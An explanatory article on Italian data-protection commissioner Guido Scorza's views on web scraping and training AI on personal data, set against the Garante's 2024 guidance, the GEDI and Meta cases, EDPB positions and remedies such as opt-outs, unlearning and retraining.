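# Guido Scorza on web scraping and personal data in AI training

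## Who Guido Scorza is and what the law requires of web scraping

Guido Scorza is an Italian technology lawyer who sat on the board of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), until January 2026. In articles and interviews during 2024, he argued that companies are not free to train artificial intelligence on any personal data they find on the open web. Companies that build generative AI models train them on enormous collections of web pages, many of which name people who have never dealt with those companies. European law allows a company to use such data only if it has one of six justifications. Scorza considers "legitimate interest", the one AI companies usually invoke, merely the least imperfect of the six.

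The board on which he sat also took up this problem. In March 2024 it opened an inquiry into Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and in May it published guidance for websites on protecting personal data from web scraping, the automated mass copying of web content. Both were acts of the whole board, unlike the opinions, which are Scorza's own.

### Scorza's career

Scorza came to data protection through software. He wrote his 1996 law thesis at LUISS university on the legal protection of software and went on to a doctorate in computer law at Bologna, as he recounts in *Guido Scorza*, a profile he wrote for the Italian government's digital team. He co-founded E-Lex, a law firm that specialises in technology, and began teaching at Bologna in 2001. He is also a journalist, and *Mr Guido Scorza*, a biography from his time on the board, lists Il Fatto Quotidiano, La Repubblica, L'Espresso and Wired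 among the publications he has written for. His books include one with Alessandro Longo on what AI does to people's lives and freedoms, and a guide to privacy for young readers and their parents. His many signed writings make it easier to tell his views from those of his institution.

He had also been legal adviser to the Minister for Innovation and had taken part in the Council of Europe's committee on regulating AI. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Parliament, elected him to the Garante in 2020, according to his biography at CPDP, a data protection conference. *Press Review of Sunday, January 18, 2026* (2026) describes him as the Five Star Movement's representative.

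When he resigned, Scorza wrote on his website that he was leaving so that the Garante could win back public trust. Rome prosecutors were then investigating all four board members for alleged embezzlement and corruption, Il Sole 24 Ore's *Privacy Guarantor* reported. The investigation was still open in November 2026, according to a Corriere della Sera story in Zazoom's *Garante della privacy si apre il caso sulla proposta di aumento* (2026). Scorza denies any responsibility. He named no new post and promised only to stay on the side of rights and freedoms "with different roles and responsibilities".

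### How the board decides

Under Italy's privacy code, each house of Parliament elects two of the Garante's four board members. For Scorza's last full year, the *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026) lists Pasquale Stanzione as president, Ginevra Cerrina Feroni as vice-president, and Agostino Ghiglia and Scorza as members. The members make decisions together in a meeting, where one of them presents the case as rapporteur. If the vote is tied, the president's vote prevails. The Garante then issues the decision in its own name.

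AI took up a good part of the agenda in those years. The announcements in the Garante's *Press room* include a fine for the facial recognition company Clearview AI in 2022, measures against the chatbots Replika and ChatGPT in 2023, a block on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025 and an order to stop Clothoff, an app that "undresses" people in photographs, that October. These were actions of the board, not of Scorza individually.

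Each of the Garante's decisions opens with the names of those who attended the meeting. The *Provvedimento del 29 gennaio 2026* (2026), from the weeks after Scorza left, lists the three remaining members. The same three took part in July in the *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026), an opinion on a draft decree about AI. These lists show whether Scorza attended a meeting, but not whether he wrote the text, argued against it, or conceded one paragraph to save another.

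A decision Scorza joined is weaker evidence of his views than an article published under his name, because several people have to agree on a decision's text and they tend to compromise. Companies can also challenge the board's orders in court, which gives its members another reason to be cautious. In its May 2024 guidance, for example, the board declined to say whether scraping is lawful in the abstract and left the question to case-by-case assessment, so readers can't infer Scorza's position from it.

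Signed articles are also imperfect evidence, because a serving member has reason to stay close to his authority's position when commenting on its work, and Scorza made his main statements on scraping while in office. They are still the best evidence available, because he gives his own reasons in them.

The board still handles cases against large AI companies. *Italian DPA fast tracks minor GDPR breaches, EUDI Wallet rules approved*, by the law firm Legance, describes a new simplified procedure for minor breaches, but it excludes companies with annual revenue above 500,000 euros, and every large AI company earns far more than that.

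### From a web page to a training set

Web scraping relies on the web's open protocols, which let a program request a page just as a person's browser does. The server will normally send it.

A crawler is a program that browses the web automatically, requesting a page, reading its links and then requesting the pages they lead to. It can do this wherever pages are open to everyone without a login. Search engines depend on crawlers, such as Google's Googlebot and Microsoft's BingBot, to build their indexes. The Garante's May 2024 guidance, *Web scraping ed intelligenza artificiale generativa*, defines mass crawling as scraping when whoever runs the crawler keeps the data for later analysis and use. The stored pages can then be made into a dataset and used to train a model.

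The Garante cited a study by the security company Imperva, which found that bots generated 49.6% of internet traffic in 2023. The figure covers automated programs of every kind, including those used by search engines and password thieves as well as AI companies. Ten years earlier the share was 43%, and the Garante linked only part of the latest rise to AI.

A developer, the company that builds the model, can get scraped data in two ways. It can run its own bot, as OpenAI does with GPTBot, which the Garante calls direct scraping. Or it can use a dataset that somebody else has scraped, which is indirect scraping. The best-known source of these datasets is Common Crawl, an American non-profit that keeps an open repository of web pages. The German non-profit LAION and the platform Hugging Face also offer them. Many developers combine the two methods, which the Garante calls "hybrid" scraping.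 Some also train on what their own users have posted, for instance on a social network, which may involve no scraping.

The route affects how easily anyone can keep data out. A newspaper can identify GPTBot in its server logs and block it. If the developer downloads the newspaper's pages from Common Crawl instead, the newspaper sees only Common Crawl's own bot, CCBot, which collects pages for many purposes besides AI. The person in the article has an even harder task, because she would have to find out that the page was in the repository and then which developers had used it.

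### The GDPR in outline

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, governs what organisations may do with personal data. It defines personal data broadly, as any information about an identified or identifiable living person. This includes names, photographs, and job titles that only one person holds. Information does not have to be secret to count as personal data.

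The law applies to "processing", which covers almost anything done with data, including collecting, storing and publishing them. Whoever decides why and how to process the data is the controller and is responsible for the processing. The controller must also be able to prove that it has complied, so a developer cannot wait for someone else to show that its training data were unlawful.

Article 6 contains the six justifications, or legal bases. A controller needs at least one of them for everything it does with personal data:

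- The person has consented.
- The controller needs the data to carry out a contract with the person, or to take steps the person has asked for before signing one.
- A law obliges the controller to process the data.
- Somebody's life depends on it.
- The controller is performing a task in the public interest or exercising official authority.
- The controller, or a third party, has a legitimate interest that requires the data, and the person's own interests or rights do not outweigh it.

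Article 9 gives stronger protection to "special categories" of data: racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. Processing these is forbidden unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Another exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public", which includes a politician's party membership if she announced it herself, but not a patient's diagnosis that someone else gave to a newspaper. A scraper that copies whole pages collects both kinds of data and cannot easily tell them apart.

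Article 21 gives people a right to object. When a controller relies on legitimate interest, a person can demand that it stop using her data, on grounds relating to her own situation. The controller must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override hers. She has this right whether or not the controller asked her beforehand, but in practice she can use it only against a controller she knows about.

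### One news story, two controllers

Suppose a local newspaper reports on its website that Maria Rossi, a baker in Parma, broke her hip when a bus hit her bicycle. Her name, occupation, town and injury are all personal data, and the injury falls into a special category because it concerns her health. They remain personal data after publication because they are still about her.

The newspaper is the publisher and also a controller, because it decided to put the story online. It needs a purpose and a legal ground for doing so. Its purpose is to inform readers about a road accident. Its legal ground is news reporting, which the Garante's guidance lists as an example of a ground for making personal data public, alongside transparency duties, public tenders and contracts with the people concerned.

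Some months later, a developer's bot copies the page, and the story ends up among billions of others in a training set. The developer is a second controller because it decided to collect the story for its own purpose, which is to build a model. It cannot rely on the newspaper's justification because it is not reporting news. It needs its own legal basis under Article 6 and, to use the detail about the broken hip, an exception under Article 9. If the page had come through Common Crawl, a third organisation would have made decisions about Rossi's data, and she would probably have heard of neither it nor the developer.

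The newspaper and the developer are each responsible for their own decision, so she has to make her case to both. Persuading the newspaper to take the story down doesn't remove the copy in the training set, and the newspaper can go on publishing the story even if she objects to the developer's use of it.

Regulators had acted against both collectors and publishers of personal data before generative AI became the issue. In 2022 the Garante fined Clearview AI 20 million euros for scraping photographs of faces from the web, which it treated as unlawful even though the pictures were public. In November of the same year the Irish authority ruled against Meta because Facebook's settings had let outsiders scrape the data of about 533 million users. The Meta case concerned platform security, not AI training, so it does not settle what a newspaper owes Maria Rossi. The two cases do establish that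 neither a collector nor a publisher can avoid its GDPR obligations by blaming the other.

### Main dates

- 31 March 2023: The Garante orders a stop to ChatGPT's use of Italian users' data. OpenAI restores the service in Italy on 28 April; a later fine in the same case did not survive the Rome court, which annulled it in 2026, as ANCI Marche (2026), a regional association of municipalities, notes.
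- 21 December 2023: The board opens a fact-finding inquiry into web scraping.
- 8 March 2024: The Garante announces its inquiry into Sora.
- 30 May 2024: The Garante announces its guidance on protecting published data from scraping, which bears the board's decision date of 20 May.
- June to October 2024: Scorza makes his main statements in his own name. They include an article on mass data collection in the online magazine Agenda Digitale, which Marzocchi (2024) and other members of the Nexa mailing list were discussing by the end of June.
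- January 2026: Scorza resigns from the board.

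## Whether publishing personal data makes them available for training

At a conference in the summer of 2024, Scorza said that data publicly available online are not for training algorithms. He was speaking in a personal capacity, according to *Italy's Scorza*, a report by Privacy Laws & Business, which organised the event. He added that developers should at least let people refuse easily and make sure the refusal works, but admitted that this would be hard to achieve.

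These are two different positions, because an opt-out makes sense only if developers may train on public data until someone refuses. The organiser's report gives Scorza's conclusion but no argument for it. The most likely argument appears in a decision that he and his colleagues on the board had adopted a few weeks earlier.

### The argument from purpose

With the Garante's *Provvedimento del 20 maggio 2024* (2024), the board adopted its guidance on scraping and explained its reasons. One recital concerns everybody who puts personal data online. It supplies the first two steps of this argument:

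1. A controller may publish personal data only on one of the legal bases in Article 6, and only for specific purposes.
2. Those purposes are normally something other than building open databases that third parties can use to train AI.
3. So the fact that anyone can open a page does not mean that anyone may train a model on it.

When the local newspaper reported Maria Rossi's accident, for instance, supplying a developer with training data was not one of its purposes. The word "normally" allows for exceptions, such as a dataset that a public body releases so that others can reuse it.

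One can object that the newspaper's purpose binds only the newspaper. The developer is a separate controller and may have its own legal basis, just as a historian who works from old newspapers need not share the editor's reasons for printing them. The board's decision supports this objection. It also reminded developers that they must identify a suitable legal basis for scraped data, which suggests the board thought one could exist.

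The objection leaves Scorza with a claim that is narrower than his headline one but still useful. Publishing personal data doesn't give developers permission to train on them, so developers can't justify training by saying the data were already public. To conclude that public data are not available for training, Scorza would also have to show that none of the six legal bases ever applies. He doesn't need to show this to support his weaker demand for an opt-out.

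### What the board was willing to say

The Garante's board was more cautious than Scorza. Its guidance leaves the lawfulness of scraping to case-by-case assessment and states that nobody may limit, deny or belittle the benefits of generative AI to society. Scorza attended the meeting where the board adopted the text, but the rapporteur was the president, Pasquale Stanzione, so there is no reason to treat Scorza as its author.

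The guidance came out of an inquiry into what websites were doing, or could do, about mass collection of personal data by AI companies. The Garante did not ask whether the companies were entitled to collect the data. Hogan Lovells' *Italian Garante launches public consultation on web scraping* (2023) dates the first announcement to 22 November 2023. The board formally opened the inquiry on 21 December, and the Garante's *Avviso di indagine conoscitiva in materia di «webscraping»*, a notice in the Official Gazette, gave trade associations, consumer groups, academics and other interested parties 60 days to comment.

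The Garante observed that debates about the GDPR and scraping usually centre on whoever scrapes, and proposed looking at the publisher instead. Under its guidance, a publisher should ask whether AI training is compatible with its purpose and legal basis for putting the data online, and consider countermeasures if it is not.

The guidelines only ask publishers to consider these measures. The board stated that the measures are not obligations under the GDPR and that publishers may weigh their cost, especially if they are small businesses. The law firm DLA Piper likewise called the guidelines "advisory and not mandatory" in its *Innovation Law Insights* (2024). Publishers must still respect the GDPR's principles, including purpose limitation and data minimisation, and secure their systems against scrapers that exploit technical vulnerabilities. A publisher can therefore decide to do nothing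 about AI crawlers, but it would be wise to record why.

### The four measures and their limits

The Garante suggested four kinds of countermeasure and admitted that none of them can stop scraping completely.

A publisher can take personal data off the open web, where most crawlers work, by requiring visitors to register before they can see it. But registration means collecting data about visitors, and the Garante warned publishers not to ask for more than they need. It cited a Finnish decision against an online shop that made customers create an account for a single purchase.

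A publisher can also ban scraping in its terms of service, as YouTube does, and sue a scraper that ignores the ban for breach of contract. The Garante described this as a purely legal precaution that operates after the event. The ban may deter some companies, but the publisher has to find out who took the data before it can sue, and by then the scraper already has them.

Monitoring traffic can reveal a bot while it is scraping, because a sudden flood of requests rarely comes from human readers. The site can then limit how many requests it accepts from particular internet addresses. The Garante said this helps protect data only indirectly. A scraper that sends its requests slowly and from many addresses may go undetected.

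The last group of measures targets the bots themselves. A site can use CAPTCHAs (small tests meant to tell people from programs), but DLA Piper warned in June 2024 that AI bots could already get past them easily. It can also change its page code from time to time so that scraping scripts break. Some sites may put phone numbers and email addresses into images, but text-recognition software can read these, and ordinary visitors cannot copy a number from them. A site can also check its server logs and block unwanted crawlers by name, but a crawler can hide its name or use a false one.

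The Garante gave most space to robots.txt, the file that specifies which of a website's pages crawlers may visit. It named three weaknesses. Crawlers follow the file only if their operators choose to. Developers can get a site's pages indirectly, through Common Crawl's CCBot. Some developers had not explained what their bots were for, and the Garante cited Anthropic's ClaudeBot as the example.

### A council that blocks one crawler

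Suppose a town council announces on its website that Maria Rossi's bakery has won the contract to supply bread to local schools. The council doesn't want its residents' names in training sets, so it adds two lines to robots.txt to tell OpenAI's GPTBot not to crawl any of the site.

GPTBot reads the site's robots.txt file and leaves without copying the page. A few days later CCBot visits. The file contains no instruction for CCBot, so CCBot copies the page, and Common Crawl adds the copy to its public repository. A developer, possibly OpenAI itself, downloads the repository and trains a model on it. Rossi's name is then in the training set, even though both crawlers obeyed robots.txt.

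The obedience in this story is realistic for the big companies. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) observed how AI crawlers behaved on websites the researchers controlled. They listed 24 names that website owners can put in robots.txt to address AI companies. Three of these are only settings with no crawler behind them, and the researchers couldn't test most of the other crawlers. Of the eight they could judge, seven obeyed the file, including GPTBot, CCBot and ClaudeBot. Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, did not. The sample is small, and the test can't detect a crawler that disguises itself. Still, a council worried about the best-known developers faces a bigger risk from leaving a crawler out of the file than from a crawler disobeying it.

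The omission is also common. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked about 3.4 million websites in Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. Between 0.7% and 3.8% of the sites in each country opted out of AI training. Among those that did so by blocking particular crawlers, the share that also blocked CCBot ranged from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland. These shares are probably too low, because the lists of sites came from Common Crawl, which rarely records a site that blocks it. In a random sample of Slovak domains, which avoids that bias, 166 of the 335 sites that opted out named CCBot. The other 169, like the council, did not. Italy was not in the study.

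Popular websites seem more thorough about blocking AI crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that 10.6% of the top million sites fully blocked GPTBot in August and September 2025, and 9.5% blocked CCBot.

The council can add CCBot to its robots.txt file, but this affects only future visits. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion images with captions. Its makers took the image addresses from Common Crawl snapshots of 2014 to 2022, before many sites began to block AI crawlers. The audit found credit card and passport numbers, and Hong and colleagues estimate that at least 136,000 images show résumés. The software for downloading the images did not check a site's current robots.txt, so a block added after the snapshot would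 not have stopped the download.

Public bodies have more difficulty preventing scraping, because Italian law requires them to publish many documents in a "transparent administration" section of their websites. A council asked ANAC, Italy's anti-corruption authority, how to apply the Garante's guidance to that section. ANAC replied in *Comune di OMISSIS* (2025) that the council may not use technical means to keep search engines from indexing it, even to prevent scraping. This seems to rule out a registration page. ANAC's answer doesn't clearly forbid blocking only GPTBot and CCBot, since that wouldn't affect Google's search results. But the same law lets people reuse the documents with no restriction beyond citing the source and respecting their integrity, and a council that singles out AI companies might have trouble reconciling the block with that rule.

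### Whether the guidance burdens the wrong party

Developers benefit from scraping, but the guidance leaves publishers to prevent it, and many are poorly equipped to do so. Liu and colleagues found that 59% of the 203 professional artists they surveyed had never heard of robots.txt, though artists have obvious reasons to care about scraping. Lawenda found that at most 2.1% of the sites on a platform or hosting service use its AI opt-out when owners must switch it on themselves, while 60% to 95% keep it when it is on by default.

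Another risk is that developers will assume they may scrape any page that doesn't block them. Hong and colleagues describe a person who found their own medical records in LAION-5B, an image dataset widely used for training. One of the dataset's creators answered that the website hosting the images was responsible.

The board stated in the decision that developers keep all their GDPR obligations, so a publisher's failure to block a crawler does not excuse them. DLA Piper also described the guidance as preliminary, issued while the Garante prepared decisions in its AI investigations. This addresses the criticism that the board let developers off, but it does little for small publishers who have to keep up with a growing list of crawlers.

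Scorza sees a more basic shortcoming in the guidance. He asked for an opt-out for data subjects, the people whom the data are about, but the publisher controls robots.txt. Rossi cannot edit the council's file, and the council could delete its two lines at any time without telling her. Balboni, Bolognini and colleagues (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, point out that the Garante's measures are consistent with EU copyright law, which lets rightholders reserve their works from data mining. That right helps an author who wants to protect her book, but not Rossi, who has no copyright in a council notice that names her.

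### When the publisher wants to share: the GEDI warning

A publisher may also supply the data willingly. In September 2024 GEDI, which publishes the newspapers La Repubblica and La Stampa, made a deal with OpenAI. According to Digital Watch's *GEDI and OpenAI deal sparks privacy warning in Italy*, ChatGPT would show GEDI's journalism with attribution and links, and OpenAI could also use the material to improve its systems.

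The Garante issued a formal warning on 27 November and announced it two days later. DataGuidance's *Italy* (2024) lists five GEDI companies among the recipients. The warning concerned data that GEDI planned to share and was not a penalty for past conduct. Tech Monitor quotes the Garante as saying that newspapers' digital archives "contain the stories of millions of people".

MLex reported that the Garante objected to GEDI's risk assessment and to its legal basis for "ceding or licensing" the data. GEDI had relied on legitimate interest, which the Garante considered insufficient for such processing, which included sensitive data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim ruling in GPDP investigation into agreements between GEDI Gruppo Editoriale* (2024). The Garante also found that GEDI had told people too little about the deal and had given them no effective way to exercise their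 rights. Balboni and colleagues add that these rights included objecting to the disclosure.

The argument from purpose is stronger here than in the scraping cases. A developer that scrapes a newspaper can argue that the newspaper's purpose in publishing is not its concern, but GEDI could hardly disregard its own purpose. It had published the stories to report the news, and giving the archive to OpenAI was a new use that needed its own justification. GEDI's agreement to the deal could not replace the agreement of the people in the stories.

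The warning drew mixed reactions on the mailing list of the Nexa Center, where members had discussed Scorza's article that summer. Guido Vetere wrote that the Garante had only done its duty, because newspapers publish sensitive data under the right to report news and cannot pass them on for other uses without the consent of the people concerned. Another member, who signed as CB, objected to treating the GDPR as humanity's defence against bad AI, and thought the real problems lay elsewhere and needed different answers.

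### Privacy and competitiveness

If every new use of published data needs its own justification, European developers may have less training data than their rivals. Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, made a version of this argument in 2024. She said AI gives an additional advantage to less democratic systems, because more data makes a system more precise and the people with the most data are those "without privacy rights".

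Scorza read the statement aloud on a panel at Ital-IA 2024, an AI conference. According to CINI's *AI Act* (2024), an Italian university consortium's record of the discussion, he didn't dispute it. He said it showed a deep awareness of how data protection, AI and democracy are connected, and concluded that Italy needed a clear institutional line between promoting AI and protecting people from it, above all when the government itself uses AI. He also called independent oversight of the government delicate when the government funds the agencies that carry it out. At the time, the government's draft AI law would have had the national cybersecurity agency both supervise AI systems and promote AI for cybersecurity.

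This is an argument for independent regulators, and it doesn't refute Meloni's economic claim. Ernesto Damiani, the consortium's president, came closer to refuting it when he warned that low-quality sources, including scraped web pages, can make a model's answers worse. If so, more data would not always mean more precision, but Europe could still lose something by having less.

Scorza evidently thinks regulation has drawbacks. At the Privacy Laws & Business conference, he said that doing business and innovating are fundamental rights. On the Ital-IA panel, he worried that AI rules would favour large companies, which can afford to comply, while smaller ones might end up operating outside the law.

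## Legitimate interest and the right to object

Scorza accepts that a developer can have a legal basis for training on scraped data. In *AI's use of personal data highlights legal gap that needs filling*, an October MLex interview, Bertuzzi (2024) reports his view that legitimate interest is just the least imperfect basis available to AI companies in the EU. Scorza said that regulators face serious dilemmas in making opt-outs work and in helping people use their rights, and that legislators need to fill the legal gap. In the public opening of the interview, he does not say what the new law should contain.

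"Least imperfect" is a comparison, so it depends on how badly the other five legal bases fit.

### Why the other legal bases fit worse

To rely on consent, the developer would have to ask Maria Rossi, the baker in the newspaper story, before copying the page about her accident. The developer has never dealt with her and doesn't know the page exists until its crawler reaches it. The developer would then have to find her address and wait for an answer, and do the same for everybody named on billions of other pages.

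The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national authorities agree common positions, took up the problem in July 2026 in a draft for public consultation, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The EDPB concludes that consent would most probably not work for scraping. It also rules out treating silence as consent, so people have not agreed to scraping just because they posted something on an open page or because their data appear on a site without a robots.txt file.

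Contract is no better as a legal basis, because Rossi has no contract with the developer. It may not even cover training on data from a company's own customers. When the Garante set its conditions for ChatGPT's return to Italy in April 2023, it told OpenAI to stop relying on contract for training and to choose between consent and legitimate interest. OpenAI chose legitimate interest. The Garante also required OpenAI to let people who had never used ChatGPT object to the use of their data.

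A private company building a commercial model can rarely claim any of the remaining three bases, which are a legal obligation, saving a life and a public task. That leaves legitimate interest, but the developer still has to show that it applies, and has to stop if it doesn't.

### The three-part test

A developer that relies on legitimate interest has to pass all three parts of a test.

A company relying on legitimate interest needs an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real, not speculative. This test is usually easy to meet. The EDPB accepts, for example, an interest in building a chatbot that assists users or a system that detects fraud. A company making a general-purpose model may not yet know what people will use it for, but it should at least say whether its aim is commercial, scientific or something else.

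The processing must also be necessary for that interest. This depends mainly on whether the developer could have reached its goal equally well by less intrusive means, such as a narrower crawl, synthetic text or pages with the names replaced. A model can learn Italian without information about Maria Rossi's hip, but that doesn't necessarily mean the processing fails this test. The EDPB says that the GDPR doesn't forbid training on large volumes of data as such, but expects developers to decide before they start scraping which personal data they can do without.

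Finally, the developer must weigh its interest against the interests and rights of the people in the data. It must consider how sensitive the data are, how much it collects, how the processing could affect people and what they could reasonably have expected. As a rule of thumb, the EDPB says that people who made their own data visible to everyone are more likely to expect others to process them. Rossi did not do this; a reporter made the data public.

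The draft gives two examples of how the balancing test might be decided. A company that collects voice recordings from the web to sell a voice generator, and does nothing to protect them or prevent misuse, fails the test. A developer of a text model will generally pass if it uses only open pages on which people have manifestly made the content public, respects copyright, limits what the model memorises, makes it easier for people to exercise their rights and publishes its sources. A crawl of the whole open web would collect much more than those pages. The newspaper's story about Rossi, for example, would not qualify for the second developer's dataset.

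The developer would also need an Article 9 exception to process data about Rossi's injury. The EDPB sees a possible solution in *GC and Others*, a 2019 ruling on search engines. The EU's Court of Justice held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A developer might use the same reasoning for sensitive data that it collects by accident despite its filters. It would then have to delete such data from its datasets when the person makes a plausible request. Rossi may therefore find it easier to have data about her hip deleted than data about her bakery, for which she would have to rely on the ordinary right to object.

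### Scorza on objecting too late

Legitimate interest lets a company use personal data without asking for consent, and the right to object is supposed to make up for that. In a June 2024 essay for Agenda Digitale, whose title translates as "AI, it's time to defend our data from mass collection: here's how", Scorza argued that the right mostly can't do this in AI training. Giacomo Tesio, another member of the Nexa mailing list, quoted the key passage to attack it, and Marzocchi answered his message.

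Scorza wrote that a person who has not objected before collection begins apparently must settle for much less than the law promises. The company will keep out of the service's outputs only the data that she has specifically identified and supplied, and she can't make it stop processing all her personal data. Scorza attributed both limits to the state of the technology. He added that for most of the companies involved, it was already too late to object before collection.

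This helps explain why he told the Privacy Laws & Business conference that an effective opt-out would be difficult, "but we must try".

### Three times to object

Suppose Maria Rossi wants to keep her accident out of a chatbot.

If Rossi objects before the developer's crawler reaches the newspaper, the developer can put the article on a list of pages to skip. Nothing about the accident then enters the dataset, unless another site has repeated the story. But to object, she has to know that the developer exists. She also has to tell it who she is and where the article appears, because many people in the country are named Maria Rossi and the name alone would not identify her.

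If she objects after collection but before training, the developer can find the article among its stored pages and delete it, so the model is never trained on it. The developer must also keep a record of her objection, or its next crawl will collect the article again. The developer may still miss pages about her that she hasn't pointed out, such as a forum thread about "the baker who got hit by the bus".

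After training, deleting the article from the dataset no longer changes the model. During training, the article slightly altered the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces, and the developer can't simply look up which of them hold the story. It has three options:

- **Output filtering.** A separate program checks the chatbot's answers and blocks any that connect Rossi with the accident. This is quick and is the remedy Scorza described, but the model itself stays the same. A differently worded question may get past the filter, and anyone who runs the model without the filter gets no protection from it.
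- **Unlearning.** The developer adjusts the parameters again so that the model behaves as if it had never seen the article. This costs less than starting over. The difficulty is in showing that the information has gone and isn't merely harder to reach, and in not damaging the rest of what the model has learned.
- **Retraining.** The developer deletes the article and trains a new model from scratch. The new model has learned nothing from that article, but the developer has to pay for a whole training run. Copies of the old model that other people have downloaded will still exist.

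### Whether the obstacle is technology or cost

Tesio called Scorza's argument technically unsound. He wrote that no technological limit stops a company from rebuilding its language model from a dataset that leaves out everyone who has asked to be excluded, and that companies already replace their models all the time for commercial reasons. In his view, the only obstacle is cost. He argued that the freedom to do business is not a right to make a profit, so a company that can't afford to respect people's rights should find another business. He also accused AI companies of exploiting the technical ignorance of people like Scorza to save money.

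Scorza is right that retraining is possible. Retraining a large model every time one person objects would be absurd, but his remark about replacing models suggests a more practical rule. The developer could delete Rossi's data from the dataset at once, filter the current model's outputs and train the next model without it. She would have to wait for that model, but the extra cost would be modest because the company was going to train it anyway. The rule only works if the company trains the next model from scratch. If it builds on the old model's parameters, the new model may retain the article's influence.

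Reliable unlearning would make much of this dispute unnecessary, but the regulators don't think it exists yet. In July 2026 the EDPB wrote that, in the current state of the art, developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. It suggested considering unlearning in the longer term, as a possible alternative to filters or retraining if it can one day guarantee deletion. The Italian consumer organisation consumer.bz.it (2025) told Facebook users more bluntly that nobody can recover or delete data after a company has used them for training.

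Tesio's argument is stronger. The technology still allows remedies, though none that is both cheap and certain, and a company that declines to retrain is choosing not to spend the money. Scorza treated the difficulty of deletion as a limit on what a person can obtain, but the EDPB's draft lists it among the consequences for people that a developer must consider in the balancing test. The more serious those consequences are, the less likely the developer is to pass, so a company that can't delete data afterwards has a weaker case for collecting them in the first place.

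### Meta and the case for asking first

The Austrian privacy group noyb, led by Max Schrems, thinks an opt-out is the wrong remedy. In a complaint to the Garante on 6 June 2024, noyb argued that Meta had no legitimate interest strong enough to justify training AI on people's data, and no other legal basis for using so much of it for undefined purposes. It also accused Meta of pretending that people had only a right to opt out, when Meta should have asked them to opt in, and of using misleading design to discourage them from opting out.

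The case for requiring consent is stronger against Meta than against a scraper. Meta knows its users and can ask them on screen, so it can't claim that asking is impossible. That claim is more plausible for people who have no account but appear in someone else's photographs.

Meta paused its European plans that month after the Irish regulator raised concerns, and relaunched them in April 2025 with an opt-out, according to the timeline in *The Illusion of Choice* (Torraco, 2025). In May a court in Cologne found that the training complied with the GDPR.

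In a note of 29 April, quoted in ANSA's *Garante privacy da fine maggio Meta userà dati personali per IA* (2025), the Garante said that both users and non-users could object to Meta's AI training through the company's online forms. Anyone who objected by the end of May would keep all their personal information out of the training. The Garante added that the right also applies to other companies' AI systems (Negri, 2025). This was the authority's advice, not a personal statement by Scorza. The interviews from around that time on his website are mostly about his new book on chatbots, though one also covers the Garante's action against OpenAI and DeepSeek.

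The effect of opting out of Meta's AI training depended on when a person objected. Meta planned to use adults' public posts from all past years, according to the Hamburg data protection authority's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025). Training began on 27 May, and people who objected from then on could no longer stop Meta from using what they had already published, as Ricciolini explained in *Meta's data collection to train AI starts today*. Il Sole 24 Ore also reproduced Meta's warning that it might still process information about people who had objected if they appeared in someone else's public image or post. The Garante's promise about "all" personal information therefore looks too generous.

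If Meta had asked for consent, everyone who did nothing would have stayed out, which is an advantage over an opt-out because most people never fill in such forms. But consent doesn't help people who change their minds later. Barczentewicz points out in *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data* that, if the trained model contains personal data, withdrawing consent could not end the processing either. Scorza's problem with late objections would therefore remain under an opt-in system, though fewer people would face it.

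### What the EDPB expects of developers

The EDPB's position is closer to Scorza's than to noyb's. In December 2024, two months after his interview, it adopted Opinion 28/2024 at the Irish authority's request. The opinion addresses four questions: when an AI model counts as anonymous, how a company can justify relying on legitimate interest to develop a model, how it can justify relying on it to deploy one, and how unlawful training affects the model's later use (EDPB, 2024). It accepts that companies can rely on legitimate interest if they meet certain conditions. Roccia says in *A view from Brussels* that the opinion gave practitioners something to cite when they relied on this basis, but notes that EDPB guidance is not binding.

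The July 2026 draft applies this approach to scraping and gives robots.txt more legal weight than the Garante did in 2024. The Garante had presented the file as an option for publishers, whereas the EDPB says developers should exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping, whether through robots.txt, a similar file called ai.txt, a CAPTCHA or a login. The file also matters in the balancing test. Users can reasonably expect a developer to train on their posts if the platform is open and warns them about scraping, but not if it blocks scrapers and tells them it doesn't allow AI training.

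What this means for the town council that blocked only GPTBot is less clear. A developer that downloads the council's page from Common Crawl could say that the site never objected to CCBot. The council could reply that its opposition to AI training was clear enough. The EDPB doesn't settle which of them is right.

The EDPB suggests that developers offer a "discretionary and prior right to object" and keep an opt-out list on which people can identify themselves before collection starts. This is close to what Scorza asked for, and would go further than the right in Article 21, which depends on a person's own situation. But the EDPB offers it as one of several safeguards that can tip the balance in a developer's favour, and a developer may choose others.

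Rossi would also have to find the list. A developer may not need to contact people individually if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but it must then publish information about its scraping. The EDPB considers it good practice to publish the addresses of scraped pages in searchable form. If developers did so, she could check whether they had the article, though she would have to check with each of them.

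### The proposed amendment to the GDPR

A year after Scorza called for legislation, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would add an Article 88c to the GDPR confirming that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. They would have to apply enhanced safeguards and give people an unconditional right to object, as IAPP's *EU Digital Omnibus amendments to GDPR to facilitate AI training* explains.

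In a joint opinion of February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, called the addition unnecessary. They said that if it stayed, legislators should clarify how the right to object would work, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a presentation on the negotiations.

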